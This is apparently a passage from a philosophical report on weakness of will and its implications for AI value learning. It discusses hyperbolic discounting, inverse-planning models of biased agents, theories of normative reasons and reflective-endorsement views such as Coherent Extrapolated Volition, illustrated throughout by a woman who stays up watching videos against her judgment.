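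Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, argues that Holton has found only a special case of akrasia. Suppose a man knows that he reasons badly in front of a dessert trolley, and so judges that he should stick to his earlier intention without reconsidering. If he reconsiders and talks himself into the cake, he acts against his judgment that he should not trust such thinking. By this reasoning, if Dana persuades herself at 10:55 that staying up is best, she may still be acting against a judgment that she shouldn't reopen the question so late. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion, treating a broken resolution as a failed attempt to deal with akrasia. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, side with Holton and add the capacity to maintain one's intentions to the capacities Smith had described.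 Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people ordinarily use the phrase "weakness of will". They concluded that several factors affect whether people apply it, so Holton's original definition was not quite right.

Whichever side is right, resolutions are useful evidence. If, at breakfast, Dana sets an 11 pm limit on her app, she shows both what she thinks best and that she expects to want something else later. Neither her viewing record nor a survey answer would show both.

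According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tamar Schapiro thinks all these accounts understate what goes wrong, because they treat it as a mistake in deciding. She follows Kant in separating a person's will from their inclinations, which she attributes to an instinctive "inner animal". An inclination puts pressure on a person, but they still have to decide what to do about it. On her view, Dana abandons her "post as deliberator" at 11 pm and goes along with the inclination as if she were only an animal. Schapiro calls this bad faith, because a person can never stop being responsible for deciding.

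Schapiro's description fits the nights when the app starts another video and Dana lets it play. It is less convincing for the nights when she makes tea, compares two series and picks one, because she is clearly making a decision. If Schapiro is right about even some of the nights, Dana's record mixes choices with failures to choose, and a system that treats every night as a ranking of two options will misread it.

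### Why 11 am and 11 pm differ

Dana's preference changes during the day. In the morning she would gladly commit herself to an early night, but by 11 pm she wants to watch. The psychologist George Ainslie explains such reversals by the way people discount delayed rewards. On his account, the present value of a reward falls steeply over the first hours of delay and more gently after that. A common formula for this, called hyperbolic discounting, is

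$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the size of the reward when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that watching is worth 6 to Dana at 11 pm, being rested is worth 10 at 7 am, and k is 0.2 per hour. At 11 am, watching is 12 hours away and being rested is 20 hours away, so their present values are 6/3.4 and 10/5.

| Time | Present value of watching | Present value of being rested |
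|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 4 pm | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 11 pm | 6.00 | 3.85 |

Dana prefers being rested until four in the afternoon, is indifferent at four, and prefers watching after that. Neither reward has changed in size, and Dana has learned nothing new about either.

Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. It is the kind used in the standard set-up for reinforcement learning. If each hour of delay multiplies Dana's rewards by the same factor δ, and watching is D hours away, then being rested is D + 8 hours away, and the ratio of their present values is

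$$\frac{10\,\delta^{D+8}}{6\,\delta^{D}} = \frac{10}{6}\,\delta^{8}$$

The delay D cancels out, so the ratio is the same at every hour. Dana prefers being rested at both 11 am and 11 pm if δ is above about 0.938, and prefers watching at both times if it is lower. An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient, but her preference will not reverse between morning and night unless something else changes.

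Under hyperbolic discounting, the eight hours between the two rewards matter more as the rewards get closer. They reduce the value of being rested by 32 per cent when viewed from 11 am, and by 62 per cent when viewed from 11 pm.

Ainslie thinks people can resist temptation by treating tonight's choice as a sign of what they will do on later nights. If Dana believes that watching tonight means watching every night, she is choosing between two long series of evenings. The later evenings are far enough away that she slightly prefers rest on each of them. With the figures above, these small preferences together outweigh tonight's temptation once the series covers 24 nights. But she has to believe that one early night will lead to many, and that one late night will spoil the rest. Holton notes that many smokers quit only after several attempts, so the belief that one lapse spoils the rest is often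 false. Dana's two early nights did not start a run, which counts against the belief that one early night leads to many.

Hyperbolic discounting explains why a person's preferences change, but it doesn't show that they act against their judgment. Dana's judgment may change along with her preference, so that each afternoon she thinks watching is best and each morning she changes her mind back. Tenenbaum replies to this possibility with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows scandalous stories about a famous client. The lawyer has good reasons for keeping quiet, understands them well and has often resisted telling the stories. At a party, the lawyer finally tells one and regrets it immediately. If this were a change of mind, the lawyer would have dropped a settled judgment for reasons they could see were bad, with no new information, and then gone straight back to it. Such a change of mind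 would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a more complicated explanation of what the lawyer did.

The same reasoning applies to Dana, and there is further evidence in her favour because she repeats her judgment at midnight while watching. Ainslie's curve is then best understood as describing the pull of each option, which on Mele's account can change while a person's judgment stays the same.

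### Putting the weakness into the model

If people's failures follow a pattern, a system could include that pattern in its model of how they choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this with hyperbolic discounting in an early paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which began with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They kept the noisily rational model's formula for choice but divided future rewards by 1 + kd, where d is the number of steps until the reward. They then inferred which combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and randomness would make a character's actions likely.

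Their characters walk around a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, but goes into the store when she reaches it. Economists call her naive because she plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her later choices correctly, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donuts.

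Alice's walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the donut store is closer to where she started. The model could explain the walk by either a lot of randomness or naivety. If Alice is naive, the model infers that she prefers the café, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut store. In another test, a character went to the donut store twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the character preferred donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, because one of the walks included a detour that could be explained as avoiding temptation.

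Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human volunteers. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier episodes that suggested a liking for the café, and rated temptation as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open. In the third, 50 people saw the character choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent thought the character preferred the café. This shows that many people do more than count choices, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, it doesn't show that most people would agree. The researchers acknowledged that the field needed a better standard than human guesses. The characters in these experiments were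 fictional, so inferences about their values couldn't be checked against the values of a real person.

The method would change what a system infers about Dana. With λ = 1 and no discounting, her record of 8 late nights in 10 means that watching is worth 1.39 points more to her than being rested. If watching is worth 6, being rested must be worth about 4.6. But if she discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2, being rested must be worth about 12, which is discounted to about 4.6 at 11 pm. Both sets of values predict the same evenings, but if the app asked Dana at 11 am whether it should lock itself that night, the first set predicts that she would choose the lock 20 per cent of the time and the second about 65 per cent. This is why Beth's detour was so informative, and why psychologists and economists run experiments in which people can commit themselves in advance.

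The model includes rewards, beliefs and discounting, but not a person's judgment. This matters for akrasia because when Alice reaches the donut store, she prefers donuts, and the model does not distinguish a change of mind from a case like Sam's. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted rewards to be what she really values. That is reasonable if she regrets the donuts, but someone who thinks that choices show what a person values could use the same equations and say that her real preference is the one she has at the door.

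More recent work applies the same approach to limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation, leaving out whatever seems unimportant. A driver who learned in North Dakota may always notice ice on the road, while one from southern California may leave it out. In the model, drivers tend to choose a picture that leads to good driving and contains few objects, but habit also affects which things they include. They then act as well as possible given that picture, even if it is badly incomplete. This is close to Aristotle's idea of knowledge not in use, since the Californian knows that ice is slippery but doesn't use that knowledge when planning.

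The researchers first simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid world and tried to recover each one's habits from 125 short drives. This worked well for ice patches and traffic cones, but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers watch for one whatever their habits, so their driving reveals little about the habit. The researchers then gave the drives of one simulated driver, who tended to ignore ice, to an inverse reinforcement learning program. The program assumed that the driver saw everything, and modelled the behaviour with an extra reward for driving on ice. Even when it could also adjust the randomness and the discount rate, its imitation was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the imitation crossed the first and mostly avoided the second.

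This result is stronger than the one for Dana's evenings, where a wrong model fitted the record perfectly. A mistake about attention can produce behaviour that none of the rewards the researchers tried could explain, and a system could detect the poor fit. The method also worked in a realistic driving simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the habits of each of 215 simulated drivers.

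However, all of those drivers were simulated, and the researchers already knew what the drivers were trying to achieve. A reward for reaching a destination without a crash is easy to write down. In Dana's case, a system would have to infer the reward, her impatience and her habits of attention, all from the same evenings.

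## The view that reasons favour an action without compelling it

A system that recovered Dana's rewards, impatience and habits of attention could model what she wants and how she tends to fall short of it, but it might still not have learned what she ought to do. On the third view, having to get up early is a reason for her to go to bed whether or not it motivates her, and it may fail to motivate her even when it outweighs her reasons to stay up. Akrasia is then unsurprising, because a person can see what the reasons support and do something else. The view also creates a difficulty for value learning that would exist even without akrasia, because reasons often leave a person free to choose among several options.

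### The favouring relation

The phrase "counts in favour of" in the definition of a normative reason comes from T. M. Scanlon, who used it in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, favouring relates a fact to a person and an action, and perhaps also to a time and circumstances. Dana's early start on Tuesday favours her going to bed at 11 on Monday, but it doesn't favour an early night for her flatmate, or for Dana on Saturday.

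A fact can favour an action that a person ought not to do. The fact that a joke is funny counts in favour of telling it, even when the speaker ought to keep quiet because the joke would badly embarrass someone.

Scanlon thought that nobody could define favouring in more basic terms. Derek Parfit agrees in *Normativity*, and compares normative concepts with those of time and logic, which we should not expect to explain in non-temporal or non-logical terms. He admits that he can offer a doubter little except examples, such as a person's reason to jump from a burning building, and that no observation could test truths about reasons. Christine Korsgaard, who rejects this position, calls it substantive realism. On this view, particular considerations in favour of actions come first, and reason is the faculty with which people recognise and respond to them.

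Other philosophers do define reasons. John Broome explains what a person ought to do by weighing considerations for and against, and defines a reason for an action as whatever plays the "for" part in that explanation. On desire-based theories, a reason is a fact that helps explain how an action would get a person something they desire. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. On these theories, Dana would have no reason to have an early night if it served none of her desires, whereas Parfit thinks she could still have a reason.

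### Weight, motive and coercion

People use "force" for three things that affect what someone does or should do. The first is the weight of a reason, or how much it counts compared with other reasons. The second is the strength of a motive, or how much it moves a person. The third is coercion, in which a threat or an irresistible impulse leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, or no alternative at all.

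On Dana's usual evening, the early start gives her a stronger reason to go to bed than the next video gives her to stay up, but the video moves her more. If her flatmate took the laptop away at 11, Dana would have to stop watching, but her reasons to sleep would be no stronger. A threat is slightly different because it can give her a new reason. If the flatmate threatened to break the laptop, Dana's wish to keep it intact would count in favour of stopping, but it would not follow that the flatmate had any right to order her to stop.

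Parfit argues that many philosophers confuse a reason's weight with its power to motivate. He quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that an absolute good would have to be something everyone necessarily pursued or felt guilty for not pursuing, and who doubted that anything had "the coercive power of an absolute judge". Parfit replies that no power, not even an omnipotent judge's, could make something a reason. He also discusses W. D. Falk, who held that people ought to do whatever they would be irresistibly moved to do after reviewing the facts. Parfit imagines reflecting on the facts and finding himself irresistibly impelled to eat light bulbs. On Falk's account, he would then be rationally obliged to eat them, even though the impulse gives him no reason to do so.

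A consideration can also have weight without moving anyone. Bernard Williams asked what difference it would make to a fanatical Nazi if there were reasons unconnected to his motives. Parfit answers that people can act wrongly even if that wrongness has no effect on them. A demand can have full authority over someone who disobeys it, as a speed limit does over drivers who ignore it. So when Dana watches until one, her failure to stop is not evidence against her judgment that she ought to have stopped.

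The weight of reasons is still connected to motivation. Parfit thinks fully rational people would always decide to do what they had concluded they should do, and then try to do it. But someone who concludes that they should jump from the burning building must still decide to jump, and an irrational person may not. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a similar view, on which practical reasoning ends with a belief about what one ought to do. Dana has reached that belief at midnight, but she has not yet decided what she will do, and more reasoning would not settle it.

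### Leibniz on explanation and Kant on authority

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an older version of this view in the *Theodicy* (1710), where he wrote that reasons incline the will without necessitating it. He was explaining how choices can be free if there is always a sufficient reason for them. In his view, a person always follows the prevailing inclination, but the choice is not necessary, because choosing otherwise would involve no contradiction.

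Leibniz counted passions and barely noticed perceptions among the things that incline us to act, so he could accept that people sometimes act against their own judgment. But he would also say everything that inclined Dana to watch on each of her late nights outweighed everything that inclined her to stop. His "reasons" are therefore close to what this report calls motives, and an observer could in principle learn their combined strength from her choices.

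In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant makes a claim about the authority of imperatives, not about why anyone complies or fails to comply with them. He wrote that imperatives use the word "ought" because they address a will that "does not always do something just because" it recognises that doing it would be good. A perfectly good will would do the same things, but "ought" would be out of place for it. Predictable choices would not refute Kant's claim, and Leibniz's could be true even if nothing had authority over anyone.

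### Whether a norm must be one that people can break

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) develops Kant's remark into an argument against the view that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their own desires. Defenders of this view often assume that people "really want" only what is consistent with their happiness. If someone mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka, we can correctly tell her that she doesn't really want to drink it. If a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin in the same sense, then he too has only made a mistake about the facts.

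Korsgaard's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle tells people what they ought to do only if they can violate it by their own lights.
2. If people always pursue whatever they believe will satisfy them most, nobody violates the principle of maximising satisfaction by their own lights.
3. So, on that assumption, the principle only describes how people's judgments affect their choices.

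Telling a friend that she ought to see a dentist would then be a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. But a reliable prediction about people is not enough to establish a norm. As Korsgaard points out, if people always cried and stamped their feet when criticised, nobody would conclude that reason required them to.

She thinks that the addict who tells himself "just this once" has usually lost control of what he does first, and then invents a calculation to hide this from himself. An observer who took his explanation at face value would attribute his drug use to a false belief when the cause was a failure of will.

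The first step of the argument depends on what "can violate" means. Douglas Lavin distinguished three readings in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004), and Jeremy Fix sets them out in *The Error Condition*. On the logical reading, some kind of action must be a violation of the principle, whether or not the person could do it. On the weak imperatival reading, the person must be able to do such an action, even if only through a mistake about the facts. On the strong imperatival reading, they must be able to do it through a failure that is itself practical. Korsgaard needs the strong reading, because the addict in her argument can already go wrong through a mistake about the facts.

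Lavin rejects the strong reading because it implies that no principle could apply to a perfectly rational agent. It is also a problem for Korsgaard's own theory, which holds that following certain principles is part of what it is to act. If being able to break those principles were equally part of acting, the nature of action would not explain why an agent is committed to following them.

Fix thinks the trouble comes from treating error as the exercise of a separate ability. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 52 is using their ability to add, but using it badly, and what adding is determines that the answer should have been 54. Herlinde Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, defends a theory like Korsgaard's in another way, by separating rules that make something an action from rules that regulate actions.

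This dispute does not affect the argument's use against revealed preference, because the logical reading is enough. If what a person prefers is by definition whatever they choose, nobody can violate the principle "choose what you prefer". Dana follows it whether she keeps watching or stops, so an app that offered it to her as advice at 11 pm would give her no guidance. Korsgaard makes a related complaint that the word "preference" suggests a ranking but leaves it unclear whether the ranking reflects the strength of a person's desires or what they have reason to pursue.

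Samuelson's axiom passes the test because a shopper can make inconsistent choices. Economists can therefore treat consistency as a norm, though a breach does not show which choice was the mistake. "Do what is best" also passes, even if Socrates was right that akrasia is impossible, because people could still break it by misjudging what is best. The argument therefore does not prove that people act against their better judgment, but it does show that someone who says Dana's choices are right because they match her preferences needs a definition of preference that allows her choices to differ from her preferences.

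Critics have applied the same test to the rule that people should take the means to their ends. *Against All Reason?*, a sceptical paper on the rule, finds some versions that are reasonable to expect people to follow and others that are possible to violate, but identifies none that is both. The difficulty is that if Dana never does anything an early night requires, an observer may conclude either that she has broken the rule or that an early night was never one of her ends.

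### Reasons that justify without requiring

If reasons can favour an action without requiring it, people who always respond to reasons could still make different choices. Philosophers often assume that a reason which justifies an action would require it if it were strong enough. Joshua Gert (2004) challenges this assumption in *Practical rationality, morality, and purely justificatory reasons*, a chapter of his book on rationality.

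*Normativity of Reasons* (Suikkanen, 2004) describes Gert's central example. Suppose you could save 40 children from starvation and disease by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone. It would be rational to risk your life for them. Now suppose you had the same chance of saving 40 children by giving $200 to charity. Many people would call it selfish to keep the money, but few would call it irrational.

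If each reason has only one strength, these two judgments lead to an absurd result. Let *c* be the strength of the reason to save the children, *l* the strength of the reason not to risk your life, and *m* the strength of the reason to keep $200. Since it is rational to go, *c* must be at least as great as *l*. Since it is rational to keep the money, *m* must be at least as great as *c*. It follows that

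$$m \geq c \geq l$$

and so you have at least as much reason to hold on to $200 as to avoid risking your life. It helps little to say that the strengths only need to be roughly equal. If a gap of up to *d* counts as rough equality, then *m* can fall short of *l* by no more than 2*d*, and the true gap between $200 and a life is surely much larger than that.

Gert's solution is to give each reason two strengths. Justifying strength makes it rational to do what would otherwise be irrational, and requiring strength makes it irrational not to act on the reason. With invented numbers, the example might look like this:

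| Consideration | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the 40 children | 90 | 1 |
| Not risking your life | 80 | 80 |
| Keeping $200 | 2 | 2 |

An action is rationally permitted if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons against it have requiring strength. You may go to the war zone, because the reasons for going have a justifying strength of 90 and the reasons against it have a requiring strength of 80. You may also stay at home, where the comparison is 80 to 1. You may give the $200 or keep it, since the comparison for keeping it is 2 to 1. You may not risk your life just to save $200, because the comparison is 2 to 80.

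Gert supports the distinction with an analogy from morality. Someone's consent can make it permissible to do what would otherwise wrong them, but consent alone never makes the act obligatory. *Brute Requirements* (2007), a critical notice, finds the analogy unpersuasive. It argues that if morality is mainly about duties to other people, as Gert supposes, that explains why a person's own interests create no moral requirements, but nothing similar is true of reasons in general.

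Suikkanen objects more directly that the needs of others can require action. Someone who could save a drowning person just by throwing a rope, but ignores the cries for help, seems to have something wrong with them beyond selfishness. Gert can accept this by giving such reasons a small requiring strength, as in the table. Suikkanen also asks why, if the two strengths are independent, every reason that can require an action can also justify it. It is hard to see how Gert could answer this without linking the two strengths more closely than he wants to.

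Suikkanen prefers to give each reason a single strength and change the example. He cites a United Nations estimate that about 350 million children need help, far more than 40, and a person who always put them first would have no life of their own. On his view, the reason to keep some room for one's own projects is strong enough to balance the children's claims, and that room includes small choices such as buying a bottle of wine. This explains why nobody has to give away everything, but it explains less well why a person may refuse the only appeal they will ever receive. Suikkanen replies that if there were only 40 such children in the world, we would not think refusal rational, so the two sides have different intuitions about an imaginary world.

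Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion from the way people ordinarily choose. In *Engaging Reason* (1999), he favoured the view that reasons make options eligible over the view that they require actions. An option is eligible if there is something to be said for it and no other option defeats it. People usually have several such options and simply pick one.

Raz thought that reasons can favour an action without compelling it because many pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Suppose Dana has a free Saturday and can go to a concert or walk in the hills. If the two were equally good, taking £5 off the concert ticket would make the concert the better choice. But she may reasonably think that neither is better even with the discount. She can go to the concert for the music or to the hills for the view without having to think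 that her reason was the stronger one.

Raz also argued that people are sometimes permitted to disregard certain reasons, which would be another explanation of why you may keep the $200. Gert asked what such a permission could be and what could justify it. *Brute Requirements* replies that the idea of reasons having two independent strengths is no less mysterious, and that it is easier to see why rationality might limit the claims that other people's projects make on our own.

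In a 2004 paper, Jonathan Dancy introduced a further category, which he called enticing reasons. These concern what would be fun, exciting or pleasant. They vary in strength and can make one option more attractive than another, but they never make it true that someone ought to choose it. If one comedy is funnier than another, Dana has a better reason to watch it, but she breaks no requirement by choosing the duller one. A critic might say that it is always a mistake to choose the less attractive of two options when nothing else favours it. Dancy can agree that Dana's choice would be odd, or a pity, and still deny that she had to choose otherwise.

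### Whether a reason could move someone without a desire

Followers of David Hume object that reasons of the kind Parfit describes could never explain what anyone does. They hold that a belief moves a person only in combination with a desire that the belief did not itself produce. On this theory, if Dana believed that she had a reason to protect her health, but had no desire that this would serve, she could not act on the belief. And if a consideration could never move her, it is hard to see in what sense it is a reason for *her*.

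Parfit follows Thomas Nagel in rejecting the theory of motivation behind this objection. In his view, a person's belief that they have a reason to act can motivate them without help from any independent desire. If Dana concludes that she should look after her health and then comes to want to, her belief may have produced that desire. Such beliefs don't always motivate people, which is why akrasia is possible.

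Korsgaard doubts that this explains anything. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she criticises both the Humean and the realist accounts of practical principles. Suppose it is simply a fact that Dana has a reason to go to bed. Korsgaard asks why Dana must care about that fact. If the realist answers that Dana has a further reason to care, the same question arises about that reason. Korsgaard also objects that eighteenth-century realists compared moral truths to mathematical ones, although nobody lives or dies for mathematical truths.

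Parfit separates two questions Korsgaard might be asking. If she is asking what guarantees that Dana will care, he answers that nothing does, and Korsgaard herself accepts that people can be unmoved by reasons they acknowledge. If she is asking why Dana should care, he answers that the reasons for having an aim are also reasons to care about achieving it. People often accept the conclusion of a mathematical proof because they see that they ought to, and nobody finds this mysterious. Parfit thinks a belief about what one ought to do can lead to action in the same way.

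The comparison helps Parfit less than he suggests, because accepting a proof changes only what a person believes, while getting off the sofa takes more than a change in belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter think realists can explain akrasia more easily than philosophers who identify judgments about what one ought to do with desires or plans, but have a harder time explaining how reasoning leads to intentions.

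Observation is unlikely to settle the dispute, because whenever someone acts on a belief about their reasons, a Humean can say that they also had a standing desire to do what they have reason to do. W. D. Ross combined the two positions. He believed in moral truths but thought that people needed a separate desire to act on them. The objection would be decisive only if every reason had to be able to move a person as they are now, and that requirement is too strict. In the version of Dana's story in which she sleeps better after watching, this is a reason for her to watch, though it cannot move her until she discovers it. Williams proposed a looser link between reasons and motivation, based on what people would conclude if they deliberated well from their existing motives.

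### What a choice shows about reasons

If weight and motivation are different, an observer cannot infer a reason's weight from how strongly it motivates someone. Parfit writes that when we watch people act, we see "not normative but motivating force". Suppose a system measured exactly how strongly Dana is drawn to the next video, from her hesitation, her pulse or how often she gives in. It would have measured motivating force, which is only one of the three kinds. To infer the weight of her reason to watch, it would have to assume that she responds to each reason in proportion to its weight.

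Even a perfectly rational person might not satisfy that assumption. Some theories define the weight of a reason as the amount of motivation that an ideally informed person would feel on considering it. In *Brute Rationality*, a review of Gert's book, Miller reports Gert's reply that the amount can fall anywhere in a range, with requiring strength at one end and justifying strength at the other. One rational person may hear about the 40 children and set off for the war zone, while another feels sorry for them and stays at home. The reason has the same two strengths for both of them, and neither has made a mistake.

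The same example shows how a system can go wrong by ranking options based on people's choices. Suppose a woman smuggles food through the war zone in March and ignores a $200 appeal for 40 other children in April. If the system assumed that each choice revealed the stronger reason, it would infer that the children matter more to her than her own safety, and that $200 matters more to her than the children. It would then conclude that she would rather risk her life than lose $200. The system could avoid this by treating the two rescues as unrelated options, but then neither choice would help it predict or understand the other.

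When several options are permitted, a rational choice shows only that nothing defeated the option chosen. Suppose Dana walks in the hills on 8 of 10 free Saturdays and goes to a concert on the other 2. The noisily rational model with λ = 1 gives the walk an advantage of 1.39 points and treats both concerts as errors. On Raz's view, there may have been no errors, and the reasons for walking may not have been stronger on any of the ten days. The 1.39-point advantage still predicts what she will do next Saturday. It may also reflect her tastes, which matter because her enjoyment of something is a reason to do it. But it does not show that walking is better, or by how much.

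Dana's weekday record is also 8 in 10, so it produces the same number, although she has most reason to stop on those evenings. A system that did not distinguish her Saturdays from her weekdays would either nag her about concerts or find her more videos. It would need information about which options her reasons left open, but the model uses only the frequency of her choices, which is the same in both records.

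## The view that a person should do what they would want on reflection

On this view, roughly, Dana should do what she would want to do after informed and careful thought. This reflective endorsement may differ from both her strongest desire at 11 pm and her judgment at midnight, so either can be wrong. But the standard still comes from her, so in principle a system could learn what she should do by learning enough about her mind. If her reasons are instead independent of what she wants, it is hard to see what a system could observe to find out what she should do.

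### Reasons that start from existing motives

Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain the action, and he acts rationally given that belief. Williams still denies that the man has a reason to drink it. On his view, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong that the action would satisfy it.

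*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) quotes Williams's later formula, that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from their existing motives. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as appetites. Deliberation can add and remove motives as well as find means to ends. Dana might realise that she could watch videos at 8 and still be in bed by 11. She might ask what would make an evening entertaining and decide that videos wouldn't. Or she might imagine the next morning so vividly that she no longer wants to stay up.

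Williams calls reasons of this kind internal. An external reason would apply to someone whatever their motives were. He argues that there are no external reasons, using Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his present motives would make him want to enlist. Could family honour still be a reason for him to do so? The argument runs roughly as follows:

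1. If something is a reason for Owen, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. An external reason would exist even if it didn't motivate him, so it can't explain his action by itself.
3. Believing that family honour is a reason to enlist could motivate him. But he doesn't believe it, so he would have to acquire both the belief and the motive.
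4. A rousing speech might give him both. Someone who believes in external reasons needs more than that, because Owen must acquire them by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation starts from the motives he already has. If it could lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has no way to reach the new motive by reasoning.

A realist such as Parfit would reject the fifth step, since he thinks people can recognise a reason and be moved by it without starting from a desire. Finlay argues in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) that most readers have misunderstood Williams and that the standard versions of Williams's argument are weak.

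Williams leaves room for akrasia. He accepts that believing that something is a reason tends to motivate people, as long as this doesn't mean it always motivates them. He also declines to say how having a reason relates to what a person ought to do. The view that Dana should do what she would want on reflection goes further, because it determines which of her conflicting reasons she should act on.

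His account is vague about what counts as sound deliberation. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness. Lillehammer's *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether the doctrine fails on its own terms because it relies on the idea of sound deliberation. The vagueness may be acceptable in a philosophical theory, but a system that has to work out Dana's reasons needs a way to determine which changes of mind count.

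### Desires about desires

Unlike the man, who is mistaken about the petrol, Dana knows what the videos are like and how late it is, and she wishes she were less drawn to them. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a wish like hers a second-order desire because it is about another desire, in this case her first-order desire to watch. He thought many animals have first-order desires but only humans evaluate their own motives in this way.

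A person can have a second-order desire without wanting to act differently. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to crave a drug so that he can learn what the craving is like, but he doesn't want to take the drug. An unwilling addict already has the craving and wants a different desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition. Dana has one too, since at 11 pm she wants her desire for sleep to determine what she does.

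This suggests that a value learner should simply ignore desires that people don't want to be moved by. Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires, so including them adds more competing desires without showing which should prevail. Dana might wish she were less drawn to videos, and also wish she were less anxious about being sensible. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. That helps with the unwilling addict, who is quite sure what he wants to be moved by, but less with someone divided about what sort of person to be.

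### Why Smith asks for advice

Peter Railton and Michael Smith proposed that a person should consult an imagined version of themselves who is better informed and more rational. Railton used the idea to explain what is good for a person, and Smith used it to explain what a person has reason to do. Copying this ideal self can lead to different choices than following its advice.

Smith shows why a person should take their ideal self's advice rather than copy what it would do, by extending Watson's story of the squash player who wants to hit his opponent with the racquet. After the match, a fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried this, he would be unable to resist hitting his opponent once he got close enough. An ideal self who knew this would want him to leave the court and calm down.

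Copying also leaves out some reasons. As Tubert explains, a person may have a reason to look something up or to become more rational, but an ideal self who already knows everything and is fully rational has no such reason. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Similarly, a perfectly self-controlled Dana could start a video at 10:45 and stop at 11, but the actual Dana would probably still be watching at one, so her adviser would tell her not to start.

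The adviser must therefore take some of Dana's psychology as given, but not all of it. Tubert's test is whether a desire depends on other desires. A craving for pickles doesn't, so the adviser treats it as part of the person's circumstances, and it can be a reason to eat some. The man wants to drink from the bottle of petrol only because he wants gin and thinks the bottle contains it, so the adviser can reject that desire, which gives him no reason to drink. Watson made the related point that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. By Tubert's test, Dana's adviser can't ignore how much she likes the videos, but the test doesn't determine how to weigh that liking against her sleep.

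### The same idea proposed for an AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a very powerful AI system a goal of this kind. His introductory example resembles the gin and petrol example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but that his *volition* is for box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

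The proposal applies this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they had several advantages that they now lack:

- *Knowing more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew what was in it.
- *Thinking faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- *Being more the people they wish they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
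- *Having grown up further together.* People shape each other's values, so the AI would have to predict how they would argue with and influence one another, not how each would develop alone.

The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky would not resolve disagreements by simple majority, since a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the goal in terms of humanity's possible "reflective equilibria". Someone reaches a reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

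A value learner would have to compute much more than a reward function that fits Dana's evenings. Let S stand for her present psychology, I for the information she lacks, and T for the procedure that turns her into her ideal self. On Smith's version of the theory, what she should do is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; U_{T(S,\,I)}(a \mid S)$$

which means the action *a* that scores highest by the standards of the ideal Dana, T(S, I), when the person who has to carry it out is the actual Dana, S. Her psychology appears twice because it is both the starting point for the ideal self and part of the situation that the ideal self advises on.

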